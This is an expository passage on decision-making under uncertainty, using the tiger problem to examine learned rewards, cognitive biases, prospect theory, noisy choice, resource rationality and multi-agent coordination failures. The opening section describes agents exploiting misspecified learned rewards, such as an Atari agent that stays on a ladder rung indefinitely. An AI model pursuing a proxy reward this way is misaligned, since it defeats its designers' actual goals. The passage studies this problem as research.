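The guess V̂ enters the plan once, at the end. If an agent instead receives a state's future value as a reward on every visit, it counts the same benefit repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage this can do and how it can arise when a program learns rewards from people's choices.

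When people compare short pieces of behaviour, their choices are likely to depend on what they expect to follow as well as on the rewards within each piece. Someone may choose vegetables over ice cream for their health without liking vegetables. The standard learning method assumes that only the rewards within the piece matter. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps by the value of the state each leads to, and the comparisons link all the states, this method, given unlimited data, learns the value function and treats it as the reward.

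The example has three states. The agent usually waits in a common state with no reward. From there it can reach an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay indefinitely or move on to a goal with a large reward *M*. The goal returns it to the common state. Suppose *M* is 20 and the agent gets out of the common state once in 100 attempts. The agent does best by repeating the full cycle, which takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

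Suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is 1 instead of −1. Staying there brings a learned reward of 1 per step, while the full cycle brings only 21/102, or about 0.21. The agent therefore stays forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result in this world.

With these numbers, a learned reward that is 93% true reward and only 7% value is enough to trap the agent, while one with 6% value does no harm. Marklund and colleagues prove that any share of value in the learned reward, however small, will trap the agent if *M* is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. The theorem covers only this example, with the long-run average reward as the objective. The researchers expect similar trouble wherever the agent can't often return to high-reward states but can easily revisit states that merely lead to them.

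In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

The tiger game has both of these features in an extreme form. Opening a door ends the game, so the player can collect the 10 only once, but it can listen as often as it likes. Listening is valuable only for choosing the right door. If a designer rewards each growl with 1 because good players listen, an undiscounted player will listen forever and never use the information it gathers. Steep discounting causes a different error, because it gives the player too little reason to gather information in the first place.

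Designers can reward progress safely by basing the reward on changes in a state's value instead of the value itself. Ng, Harada and Russell described such a method in 1999. The player would gain reward when the lead rose from one to two and lose the same amount when it fell back, so it could not gain by letting the lead go back and forth.

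## Cognitive biases in belief and in evaluation

A tiger player can want the right rewards, discount them correctly and still misjudge the value of opening a door because it reasons with a systematic error. Psychologists call such an error a cognitive bias when people tend to make it in the same direction. A bias can distort the player's belief about where the tiger is, or its evaluation, the step that combines that belief with the rewards. Telling the player the true odds would correct only a bias in belief.

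### Misjudging the strength of evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio of the new observation, which is 17/3 for a growl. One formula covers several biases by raising each factor to a power:

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{old odds})^{a} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{c}$$

Both powers are 1 for a correct reasoner. An agent with *c* above 1 overrates new evidence, and an agent with *a* below 1 neglects what it knew before.

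The player that believes its hearing is 95% accurate, when it is actually 85% accurate, multiplies the odds by 19 at each growl, so its *c* is 1.70. It opens a door at a lead of two because it expects 9.70 from opening, while listening for another growl would leave it with at most 9. The correct value of opening is 6.68. At the start of the game the player expects a total of 7.49, but its policy earns 3.99, while the best policy earns 5.16. A smaller error would reduce its earnings by the same amount, since a player opens at a lead of two whenever it believes its hearing is more than about 89.5% accurate.

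Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, simulated this mistake over 2,500 games per setting. A planner that believed the accuracy was 95% found the safe door in 97.0% of games and earned 3.92 on average. With the correct figure, it found the door in 99.6% of games and earned 5.36. These results are within chance variation of the exact values, which are 96.98% and 3.99 for opening at a lead of two, and 99.45% and 5.16 for opening at a lead of three.

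Cooper and Velasquez also tested a planner that receives a bonus for reducing its own uncertainty, and they suggest that the bonus partly protects it against an overrated sensor. In the tiger game, this planner earned 4.30 with the same false belief, 0.38 more than the ordinary planner, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.53. The bonus could hardly have helped, because the overconfident planner's belief has almost no uncertainty left at a lead of two, and all further listening could earn it a bonus of at most 0.02.

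Underrating the sensor did little harm in these simulations. A planner that believed the sensor was 70% accurate earned 5.20. The planners looked only four steps ahead, and with that horizon even a planner that underrates the sensor opens at a lead of three. With unlimited foresight, it would wait for a lead of four and earn only 4.19.

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) reports more extreme behaviour from two agents built on language models. In all 40 of its games, each agent opened a door on the first turn, after a single observation that was 85% accurate. Each chose correctly 32 times and had an average score of −12. One of them kept an explicit belief in words, which made no difference to its results. Opening after one observation would be justified only if the player believed observations were about 99% accurate, but the agents may not have believed this and may never have compared opening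 with listening. In a variant where the agent's belief ignored every observation, the agent was still listening when time ran out in 23 of 25 games.

Ignoring prior knowledge can make an agent act too early or too late. Suppose the tiger is behind the left-hand door in nine games out of ten, but the player ignores this base rate. Once it has heard three more growls from the right than from the left, it values opening the left-hand door at 9.40 and does so. The true odds that the tiger is on the right are 4,913 to 243, so opening the left-hand door is worth only 4.82 and the player should keep listening. If the growls favour the left, the player again waits for a lead of three, although it should open the right-hand door at a lead of two, when doing so is already worth 9.62.

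A player may also underweight its current belief each time it hears a new growl, which limits how confident it can become. When *a* is 0.6, growls from one door never count for more than 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 growls, however many the player hears. A player that waits for the confidence that a lead of three growls should give therefore never opens a door.

### Confirmation bias

An agent that overrates every growl does so equally for both doors, whereas one with confirmation bias reads new evidence as support for whatever it already believes. Rabin and Schrag (1999) model this bias in *First Impressions Matter*. Their agent correctly reads evidence for the hypothesis it currently favours, but with probability *q* it misreads contrary evidence as favourable, without knowing it.

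In the tiger game, the player hears the first growl correctly and then leans towards one door. It opens the other door when it thinks the lead has reached three growls, and always expects a reward of 9.40.

| Probability of misreading a contrary growl | Probability of opening the tiger's door | True value of opening | True value of the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55% | 9.40 | 5.16 |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 6.34 | 2.37 |
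| 0.5 | 7.7% | 1.48 | −2.15 |
| 1 | 15% | −6.50 | −9.50 |

If the player could decline the game and receive 0, it should do so for any *q* above about 0.39. Similarly, Rabin and Schrag conclude that an employer may prefer that an agent with this bias gather no information before investing, even if information is free, because the agent would become too confident and take too much risk.

More evidence may not cure the bias. Let θ be the accuracy of each signal. An agent that favours the wrong hypothesis perceives support for it with probability (1 − θ) + qθ. When this exceeds one half, the agent tends to become surer of its mistake. Rabin and Schrag prove that an agent can then become permanently convinced of the wrong hypothesis, and the condition is

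$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{2\theta}$$

When growls are 85% accurate, the threshold for *q* is 0.41. With *q* at 0.5, a player that listened forever would become certain of the wrong door in 4.8% of games. If the growls were only 60% accurate, the figure would be 34%.

Rabin and Schrag expect the same qualitative results if the agent overlooks contrary evidence instead of misreading it. But the threshold for overlooking is exactly twice as high, 0.82 in the tiger problem, because a misread growl shifts the perceived lead by two compared with the truth, while an overlooked one shifts it by one.

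A severe bias can make an agent favour the less likely hypothesis. Suppose signals are 75% accurate, *q* is 0.95, and the agent has perceived four signals for hypothesis A and three for B. The agent gives A odds of 3 to 1, but someone who knew about the bias would give A odds of only 0.63 to 1. Any signals the agent perceived as supporting B while it preferred A were probably genuine, whereas it may have misread many of the signals for A. With these numbers, the agent ends up favouring the less likely hypothesis just over 0.5% of the time. But with signals that are 60% accurate and *q* at 0.5, Rabin and Schrag calculate that this happens about 27% of the time after 50 signals. They also prove that, averaged over all cases, the agent's preferred hypothesis is still right more often than not.

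In a 1991 experiment by Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical accounts of two accidents. Afterwards, 54% of supporters were more favourable to nuclear power and 7% were less favourable, while 45% of opponents were more opposed and 7% were less opposed. Prior beliefs may reasonably affect how someone interprets an ambiguous report, but it is a mistake to then count that interpretation as new evidence for the same beliefs.

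### Explaining behaviour by character

People tend to attribute too much of another person's behaviour to character and too little to circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. *Modeling Cognitive Biases in Decision-Theoretic Planning for Active Cyber Deception* (Shinde and Doshi, 2024) combines this error with confirmation bias in an interactive POMDP, a model in which the hidden state includes the other agents' beliefs and how they make decisions.

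A hacker has entered a computer that may be a critical system or a decoy, and its defender may be active or passive. An active defender intervenes on a critical system but not on a decoy, and a passive defender never intervenes. Suppose the computer is a decoy and nothing happens. A hacker who knows it is a decoy learns nothing about the defender, who would have done nothing whether active or passive. The biased hacker doesn't distinguish the two kinds of computer and reasons that an active defender does nothing only half the time, so it raises the probability that the defender is passive from 1/2 to 2/3. A fully cursed buyer makes the same mistake by ignoring how the seller's offer depends on what the seller knows.

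Confirmation bias then slows the correction. Shinde and Doshi model this by raising the likelihood of each observation to a power below 1. The more the observation conflicts with what the hacker predicted, the smaller the power. In their example, the hacker next sees a deception that points to an active defender. Correct updating would raise the probability of an active defender from 0.33 to 0.74, but the biased hacker raises it only to 0.60.

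Over 100 simulated attacks of each kind, hackers with both biases stayed on the decoy for 6.26 steps on average, and unbiased hackers for 2.37. Part of this difference comes from missing information, because the biased hackers also didn't know that decoys existed. No people took part, so the results don't show whether real hackers resemble the simulated ones.

### Prospect theory

A player with a correct belief can still misjudge the value of a door. The best-known account of how people evaluate risks is prospect theory. In the version that *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) proposed, people value gains and losses instead of final wealth, and they replace probabilities with decision weights.

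Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the theory the form that most later work uses. For a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, a person adds the value of each outcome multiplied by its weight. The two functions are

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{g}}{\left(p^{g}+(1-p)^{g}\right)^{1/g}} \qquad\qquad v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88} & x\ge 0\\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & x<0\end{cases}$$

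with *g* at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The weighting function inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. A 5% chance of a gain counts as 13%, and a 95% chance as 79%. The value function makes each further unit of gain or loss matter slightly less than the one before. It also makes a loss count 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, which is called loss aversion. Together the functions produce a fourfold pattern that Tversky and Kahneman found in their experiment. People avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely.

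In the tiger game, a player that keeps the original rewards but applies the probability weights when it values a door can still play badly.

| Lead | Chance of the tiger | Weight given to that chance | Correct value of opening | Value with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 6.68 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.55% | 2.7% | 9.40 | 6.71 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 0.8% | 9.89 | 8.95 |

At a lead of two, the chance of the reward also shrinks, from 97% to 84%, so the player values opening at 0.84 × 10 − 0.081 × 100, or about 0.3. It opens only at a lead of four and earns 4.19 instead of 5.16. Unlike the overconfident player, which opened too early, this one waits for more growls than it needs, even though it has almost ruled out the danger.

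Loss aversion changes the result again. With the value function included, opening at a lead of three is worth 3.67, but each growl is a loss and counts as −2.25. The player then values the whole game at −5.87 at best, so it will decline if it can, giving up a game that is actually worth 5.16. If it has to play, it opens at a lead of three, as it should, because the exaggerated penalties for the tiger and for growls push the number of growls it wants in opposite directions and here cancel out. This assumes the player counts each growl as a separate loss. If it subtracted the growls from the final reward instead, it would experience far fewer losses and might accept the game.

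Loss aversion is an error only if the true objective treats gains and losses alike. If losing 1 really hurts 2.25 times as much as gaining 1 pleases, the objective should include that. The probability weights are harder to defend this way, because they don't describe how good or bad any outcome is.

### Altering one term of the Bellman equation

Biases found in separate experiments are hard to compare. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, put them in a common form by starting from the Bellman equation and altering one term for each bias. They did this to study how well a program can infer someone's rewards from biased behaviour.

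Here, P_a(s′) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s′*, *r* is the reward for that transition, and Q_a is the average of r + γV(s′) over the possible next states. Each agent recalculates its state values V(s) with its own version of the equation until the values stop changing.

| Agent | Its calculation of V(s) | Term altered |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | $\max_a \sum_{s'} P_a(s')\,[r+\gamma V(s')]$ | None |
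| Boltzmann | $\sum_a Q_a e^{\beta Q_a} \big/ \sum_a e^{\beta Q_a}$ | The maximum |
| Illusion of control | $\max_a \sum_{s'} P^{n}_a(s')\,[r+\gamma V(s')]$, where $P^{n}_a(s') \propto P_a(s')^n$ | The probabilities |
| Optimism or pessimism | $\max_a \sum_{s'} P^{\omega}_a(s')\,[r+\gamma V(s')]$, where $P^{\omega}_a(s') \propto P_a(s')\,e^{\omega[r+\gamma V(s')]}$ | The probabilities |
| Prospect bias | $\max_a \sum_{s'} P_a(s')\,[f(r)+\gamma V(s')]$ | The reward |
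| Extremal | $\max_a \sum_{s'} P_a(s')\,\max\{r,\,(1-\alpha)r+\alpha V(s')\}$ | The sum of reward and future value |
| Myopic discounting | As for the rational agent, with a smaller γ | The discount factor |
| Myopic value iteration | As for the rational agent, but repeated only *h* times | The number of steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | $\max_a \sum_{s'} P_a(s')\,\dfrac{r+V(s')}{1+kV(s')}$ | The discounting |

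Chan and colleagues' agents can see the state, but the same changes work in the tiger problem if beliefs take the place of states.

An agent with an illusion of control overestimates how predictable the world is. When *n* is above 1, the agent treats likely outcomes as even likelier, and as *n* grows it acts as if nothing were random. An *n* of 1.70 raises the player's odds of a safe door at a lead of two from 289:9 to 361:1. The player then values opening at 9.70, the same as if it had overrated its hearing at 95%.

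Optimism shifts probability towards better outcomes. With ω at 0.01, the odds of a safe door triple, because the two outcomes differ by 110 points and e^1.1 is 3.0. At a lead of two, the player values opening the door at 8.87 and opens it. With ω at −0.01, a pessimistic player values opening the same door at 0.59. The effect of ω depends on the units of reward, so if every payoff is ten times larger, the exponent is too.

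The extremal agent judges an experience by its best moment, a simplified form of people's tendency to neglect how long an experience lasts. When α is 1, it ignores the penalty for a growl as long as something better follows. It never opens a door, because one more growl always improves its chance of getting the 10.

Prospect bias keeps the correct probabilities but values gains as f(r) = log(1 + r) and losses as −*c* log(1 + |r|), where *c* measures loss aversion. The logarithm flattens large payoffs much more than Tversky and Kahneman's power of 0.88 does. With *c* at 1, the tiger's penalty counts less than twice as much as the reward, instead of ten times as much, so the player opens after a single growl and earns −7.50. Raising *c* doesn't help, because it also increases the penalty for listening. This version of prospect theory makes the player reckless, whereas the 1992 probability weights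 made it too cautious. Readers may therefore need a bias's exact formula, not just its name, to predict even the direction of the error.

The method also leaves out errors in forming the belief. The equation starts from a state, or from a belief the agent already has, so altering its terms can't make an agent misread a growl. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) allows for both kinds of error by giving the agent two policies, either of which may be biased. The recognition policy turns observations into beliefs, and the decision policy turns beliefs into actions.

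### Noise in choosing

The Boltzmann agent is different from the others in the table, because it can estimate every value correctly and still choose badly. It picks each action with a probability that rises with its value:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a')}}$$

This rule is also called softmax. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and when β is large the agent almost always picks the best one.

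With β at 1, a tiger player at a lead of two correctly values listening at 7.84 and opening at 6.68, yet it opens 24% of the time. At the start of the game, where listening is worth 50.16 more than opening, it practically never opens. It makes mistakes often only when they lose little reward. These mistakes lower its average reward, so it has regret, but its value estimates have no error.

Raising the payoffs distinguishes this noise from a bias. If every payoff doubles, the softmax player's chance of opening at a lead of two falls from 24% to 9%. The player that overrates its hearing still opens every time, because doubling the payoffs doesn't change how it ranks its actions.

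Chan and colleagues also use the softmax average when calculating V(s), so the agent accounts for its own future mistakes. With the two action values above, it values a lead of two at 7.57 instead of 7.84. The lower figure is correct for an agent that keeps choosing this way. An agent that chose noisily but expected to choose perfectly in future would overestimate the state's value, like the naive agent that doesn't foresee its own impatience.

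### Fitting biased learners to people

Ceren (2016), in *Learning to Act Optimally in Partially Observable Multiagent Settings*, describes an attempt to fit such biases to real behaviour. In the experiment, 43 people each watched 20 flights of a drone across a four-by-four grid. A hostile drone was visible only at the start and ended the game in a loss if the two met. The model of how people judged their chances was Q-learning with two added biases:

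$$Q(s) \leftarrow \varphi\,Q(s) + \alpha\left[(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \gamma\,Q(s') - \varphi\,Q(s)\right]$$

Here α is the learning rate and φ is the fraction of the old estimate that the learner remembers. The learner mistakenly credits a fraction ε of each reward to neighbouring squares. Ceren then passed the estimates through a probability-weighting function, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^β), to predict people's judgments.

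Forgetting alone can cause a large bias. If φ is 0.9, α is 0.1 and the correct value is always the same, the estimate settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 53% of that value. More practice doesn't help, because by then the learner forgets as much at each step as it learns.

Adding the biases to the model improved its predictions only slightly. The total squared error was 416 for ordinary Q-learning, 409 with forgetting and misplaced credit, 406 with probability weighting alone, and 401 with all three. Ceren reports that the differences are significant, and he tested each model on data he had not used to fit it. But the full model's error was less than 4% lower than that of ordinary Q-learning, so most of what people did in this task remains unexplained.

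### Can a bias be a good use of limited computation?

People have limited time, memory and attention, but calling all these departures errors assumes that the agent could calculate the right answer without using any of them. According to the view known as resource rationality, some biases are the best that an agent can do within those limits.

Jarrett and colleagues' planner gives one way to write the idea down. The agent maximizes its expected reward minus three costs, which rise as its choices, its model of the world and its belief updates move away from some default. For a single choice, with a default policy π₀ and a cost rate α, it maximizes

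$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \alpha \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The solution is to choose each action with probability proportional to π₀(a)e^(Q(a)/α). If the default π₀ gives every action the same probability, this is the softmax rule with β = 1/α. The apparent noise in these choices is therefore optimal for an agent when choosing precisely takes effort.

In the tiger game, a player with limited memory can be right to open a door early. To open at a lead of two, it has to distinguish only three situations: level, left ahead by one and right ahead by one. To open at a lead of three, it has to distinguish five. Waiting for a lead of three raises its reward from 3.99 to 5.16 per game, so it should open at two if the burden of remembering two more situations outweighs the extra 1.17. An agent that plans from a few imagined futures may also benefit from imagining extreme ones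 more often than they occur.

Limited memory excuses a policy only if no other policy that needs the same memory earns more. Suppose a player opens as soon as two growls in a row come from the same door. This rule also distinguishes only three situations, depending on which door growled last, if any. But it earns just 2.31, because it discards the count whenever the growls disagree. Another rule earns 3.99 with no more memory, so limited memory can't justify this one.

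Limited computation also explains a crude policy better than it explains a false estimate. A player that opens at two to save memory can still know that the door is worth 6.68. The player that expects 9.70 saves no computation by its mistake, since multiplying the odds by 19 is no easier than multiplying them by 17/3.

The argument is weakest in the penalty it assigns to thinking. Almost any behaviour is optimal under some such penalty, so a penalty inferred from the behaviour can't show that the behaviour was sensible. Researchers have to measure it separately, for example by giving people more time and checking whether the bias shrinks as predicted. Finding the best shortcut can also take more computation than solving the original problem, so the agent must usually have acquired it beforehand, through evolution or practice. The shortcut therefore suits the conditions in which the agent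 acquired it. If the tiger's penalty rose from 100 to 1,000, opening at a lead of two would be worth −20.5, and a player that kept its old habit would lose far more than it gained by saving memory.

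## When an action's worth depends on what others do

A second agent's choice can depend on what it expects the first agent to do, whereas the tiger stays behind its door whatever the player expects. Game theorists illustrate this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

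A hunter who thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability *q* values stag at 4q and hare at 3, so stag is the better choice only if *q* is above 75%. If both hunters think the probability is lower than that, both hunt hare. Each then sees the other do as expected, and each gets 1 less than if both had hunted stag.

The hunters suffer this loss even though their estimates are accurate. Against a partner who hunts hare, stag is worth 0 and hare is worth 3, so neither hunter could have done better by changing only their own choice. Game theorists call such a set of choices a Nash equilibrium. The stag hunt has another one, in which both hunt stag, and two agents with accurate estimates can end up in either. Their values are correct given what the partner does, but they are a poor guide to what the pair could achieve.

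The outcome can still result from a real error. Suppose the partner would hunt stag 90% of the time, but the hunter believes the figure is 50%. The hunter then values stag at 2 when it is worth 3.6, and so hunts hare. If hunters see only their own catch, this hunter receives 3 every time and never discovers the mistake.

A hunter who looks beyond the current round may try stag anyway. The attempt loses 3 if the partner hunts hare. If it persuades the partner to hunt stag from then on, it gains 1 in every later round, which is worth γ/(1 − γ) in total. The attempt is therefore worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is above 0.75, even when a single attempt is certain to persuade the partner.

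### Learning beside a partner that is still learning

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studies agents that share every reward but have to learn what their actions are worth. An independent learner applies ordinary Q-learning to its own actions and ignores the other agent. In the paper's climbing game, each agent chooses an action, and both receive the reward assigned to that pair of actions.

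| | Second agent plays a | Second agent plays b | Second agent plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First agent plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint choice is for both agents to play *a*, but at first they try their actions more or less at random. Against a random partner, the first agent earns an average of −6.33 from *a*, −5.67 from *b* and 1.67 from *c*. The second agent's averages are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both agents therefore turn to *c* and earn 5.

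With the second agent now playing *c*, the first agent finds that *b* brings 6 and switches to it. The second agent then finds that *b* brings 7 and switches too. Neither moves on to *a*, because an agent that tries it alone gets −30. Claus and Boutilier's simulated learners followed this sequence and settled on a reward of 7, which is 4 less than the best available. Claus and Boutilier prove that, under suitable conditions on learning and exploration, such learners almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. They add that reaching one can take a very long time in complicated games, because the agents explore less and less.

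Unlike the hunters, these agents misestimate their actions' values. An average of −6.33 for *a* is correct if the partner chooses at random, but the partner is learning and could come to match *a*. If the second agent always gave its best reply, the first agent's actions would be worth 11, 7 and 5. Its early averages are too low by 17.33 for *a*, 12.67 for *b* and 3.33 for *c*, so the error is largest for the best action.

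*Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) calls this relative overgeneralization. Agents prefer a worse equilibrium because their part in it does better when paired with arbitrary actions by the others. Wei and Luke say that this takes at least three actions per agent, but the stag hunt has only two, and hare still does better on average than stag against a partner who chooses by coin toss. This can happen because the hunters don't share their rewards. If two agents share every reward and have two actions each, the average advantages of their actions in the worse equilibrium must add up to a negative number, so they can't both prefer it.

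More agents make the problem worse. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a climb game for *n* agents in which one of three actions gives a reward of *n* if everyone chooses it, nothing if only some do, and *n*/2 if nobody does. With six agents, an agent whose partners choose at random receives an average reward of only 0.02 from the best action and 0.40 from either of the others.

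The learner also can't tell why a reward was low. A teammate may have changed its policy or been exploring, or the game itself may be random (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, 2012). If ten agents each explore 10% of the time, at least one is exploring in 65% of rounds.

### Seeing what the partner did

An obvious fix is to let each agent see the other's action. A joint-action learner estimates a value for every combination of actions and counts how often its partner has chosen each action. It can therefore learn that −30 comes from a mismatch and that playing *a* together brings 11.

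Claus and Boutilier found that learning the values of joint actions helped surprisingly little. In a simple game where two agents earn 10 for matching and 0 otherwise, joint-action learners coordinated only somewhat faster than independent ones. To choose an action, they still average the joint values over their partner's past behaviour, which gives nearly the same value an independent learner learns directly. Joint-action learning also adds a new weakness, because a belief based on a long record changes slowly, and an agent may keep preparing for a choice its partner has already abandoned.

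Claus and Boutilier show the effect of the stakes in a second game. The agents earn 10 if both play *a* or both play *c*, and 2 if both play *b*. They receive a penalty *k* if one plays *a* and the other plays *c*, and 0 otherwise. Against a random partner, *a* averages less than *b* when *k* is below −8. In the simulations, joint-action learners reached one of the two best outcomes less often as the penalty grew.

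These learners settle for 2 even though they have learned that 10 is possible. Claus and Boutilier therefore tried optimistic learners, which valued each action by the reward it would earn if the partner chose the best matching action. With a penalty of −10, optimism alone did badly because both *a* and *c* look worth 10, and two agents that pick between them at random earn an average of 0. Weighting the optimistic value by the probability that the partner would choose the matching action led to a reward of 10 every time. Mixing the optimistic value with the ordinary one did too, with smaller losses during learning. Claus and Boutilier call these experiments preliminary.

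Joint values also become too numerous to learn. With seven agents and six actions each, there are 42 values per state if each agent values only its own actions, but 279,936 if an agent values every combination. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that a network for joint actions failed to learn the correct values for the many-agent climb game in the time allowed.

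### Optimism and the bias it adds

An independent learner can avoid relative overgeneralization if it judges an action by its best result instead of its average. Distributed Q-learning does this by raising its estimates after good results and never lowering them. In the climbing game it values *a* at 11, *b* at 7 and *c* at no more than 6, so it plays *a*.

Valuing an action by its best past result fails when rewards are random. Matignon and colleagues describe a variant of the climbing game in which the reward for playing *b* together is 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but a learner that remembers only the best result values *b* at 14.

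Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that it uses a learning rate α when a result is better than expected and a smaller rate β when it is worse. If both rates are small, the estimate Q for an action settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(r-Q,\,0)\right] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(Q-r,\,0)\right]$$

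The table gives the first agent's estimates in the random variant while its partner is still choosing at random.

| Downward rate β | Estimate for a | Estimate for b | Estimate for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to α (ordinary Q-learning) | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| One tenth of α | 6.67 | 6.13 | 4.17 |
| One twentieth of α | 8.64 | 9.28 | 4.55 |
| Zero | 11 | 14 | 5 |

With β at a tenth of α, both agents lean towards *a*. At a twentieth they lean towards *b*, and once they play it together they value it at 13.33, although it pays 7 on average. If β is more than a seventh of α, the second agent goes back to *c*. For both agents to lean towards *a* in this game, β has to be between about 7% and 14% of α, and a designer who doesn't know the rewards can't calculate that range in advance. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that hysteretic learners can converge to inferior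 joint policies when rewards are random.

Lenient learning uses the fact that the early losses come from the partner's exploration, which fades, while randomness in the rewards persists. Wei and Luke's learner starts by judging actions mainly by their best results and gradually shifts to averages. In the climbing game, the shift is safe once both agents usually play *a*, because *a* then has the highest average for both, provided each agent picks an action at random less than about half the time.

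Wei and Luke compared their method with five others, including distributed and hysteretic Q-learning, on repeated games and on games with several states. Theirs was in the top-ranked group more often than any other. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that a lenient learner that used neural networks was more likely than a hysteretic one to find the best policy in tasks where agents carry objects together. But lenient learners overestimate their actions while the leniency lasts. If it ends too early, they abandon *a*, and if it ends too late, lucky rewards can mislead them.

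*Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bases the timing on the learner's own predictions. The more likely a result is under those predictions, the more fully the learner accepts a downward correction. The overestimation therefore shrinks as the predictions improve, but surprising results still have little effect, including those that are surprising only by chance.

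### Almost knowing that the other knows

Agents that know all the payoffs can still fail to coordinate if they are unsure what the others know. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an extreme example, which also works with the stag hunt's payoffs. Suppose the forest has stags only on some days, and hunting stag on any other day pays 0. Only the first hunter knows which kind of day it is. On a stag day, her computer automatically sends the second hunter a message. His computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive, which happens with a small probability ε each time. Each hunter sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

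On a day without stags, the first hunter sends no message and hunts hare. If the second hunter has sent nothing, either there are no stags or the first hunter's message failed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, 51% of days have no stags and 49% have them. If ε, the chance that a message fails, is 1%, the second hunter gives stags a probability of less than 1% and hunts hare.

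Now suppose the first hunter has sent one message and received no confirmation. Her message may have failed, with probability ε, or it arrived and the confirmation failed, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that her own message failed is therefore

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{2-\varepsilon}$$

This is just over one half. In that case the second hunter has sent nothing and hunts hare, so the first hunter has less than a 50% chance of a partner if she hunts stag, and she needs 75%. She therefore hunts hare, although she can see that there are stags. The second hunter makes the same calculation after sending one message, because his partner may be in the position just described. The same argument applies to any larger number of messages.

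Neither ever hunts stag, even though on 99% of stag days both know there are stags, and their computers exchange about 100 messages on average. They lack common knowledge, which would require that both know there are stags, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each again estimates every value correctly, given what the other will do.

The confirmations cause the trouble. If the computers sent only the first message, the first hunter would know that it arrives 99% of the time. Hunting stag would be worth 3.96 to her, the second hunter would join her whenever he received the message, and the plan would work. Extra information about what the partner knows therefore makes both hunters worse off, which can't happen to a lone Bayesian agent that is free to ignore it.

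A mediator who informs both hunters also solves the problem, as *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows for a similar game. If each hunter's message fails independently with probability ε, a hunter who receives one believes with probability 1 − ε that the other did too, so they can coordinate on stag when ε is below 25%. But the coordination failure doesn't depend on the odd details of Rubinstein's story, since *Faulty Communication* finds that it still occurs with more realistic timing of messages and in some arrangements with more than two players.

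The result depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for hare were 1, a hunter would need only a 25% chance that the partner would join in hunting stag, so a chance of nearly one half would be enough. The argument works only when hare is the better choice against a partner who is about equally likely to hunt either.

### A small doubt about the payoffs

In 1993, Carlsson and van Damme reached a similar result without any messages. In their "global game", each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. Suppose the payoff for hunting hare, *h*, varies from day to day, and each hunter sees *h* plus a little private noise. If both knew *h* exactly, both hunting stag and both hunting hare would be equilibria for any *h* between 0 and 4.

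A hunter whose signal is above 4 hunts hare, because hare seems to be worth more than even a successful stag hunt. Now take a hunter whose signal is exactly 4. The partner's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower, as long as the noise is small compared with the day-to-day variation in *h*. The partner therefore hunts hare with a probability of at least one half, which makes stag worth at most 2. This hunter chooses hare too, and so do hunters with signals slightly below 4. Each such step lowers the signal above which everyone hunts hare, until it reaches a value *k* where the two choices are equally good:

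$$4\times\tfrac12 + 0\times\tfrac12 = k, \qquad\text{so } k=2$$

The same argument, starting with days when *h* is below 0, shows that everyone hunts stag when their signal is below 2, which leaves a single equilibrium. When hare is worth 3, both hunters choose it, however small the noise. This rule is also the best reply to a partner who chooses by tossing a coin, although here the probability of one half comes from reasoning about the partner's signal.

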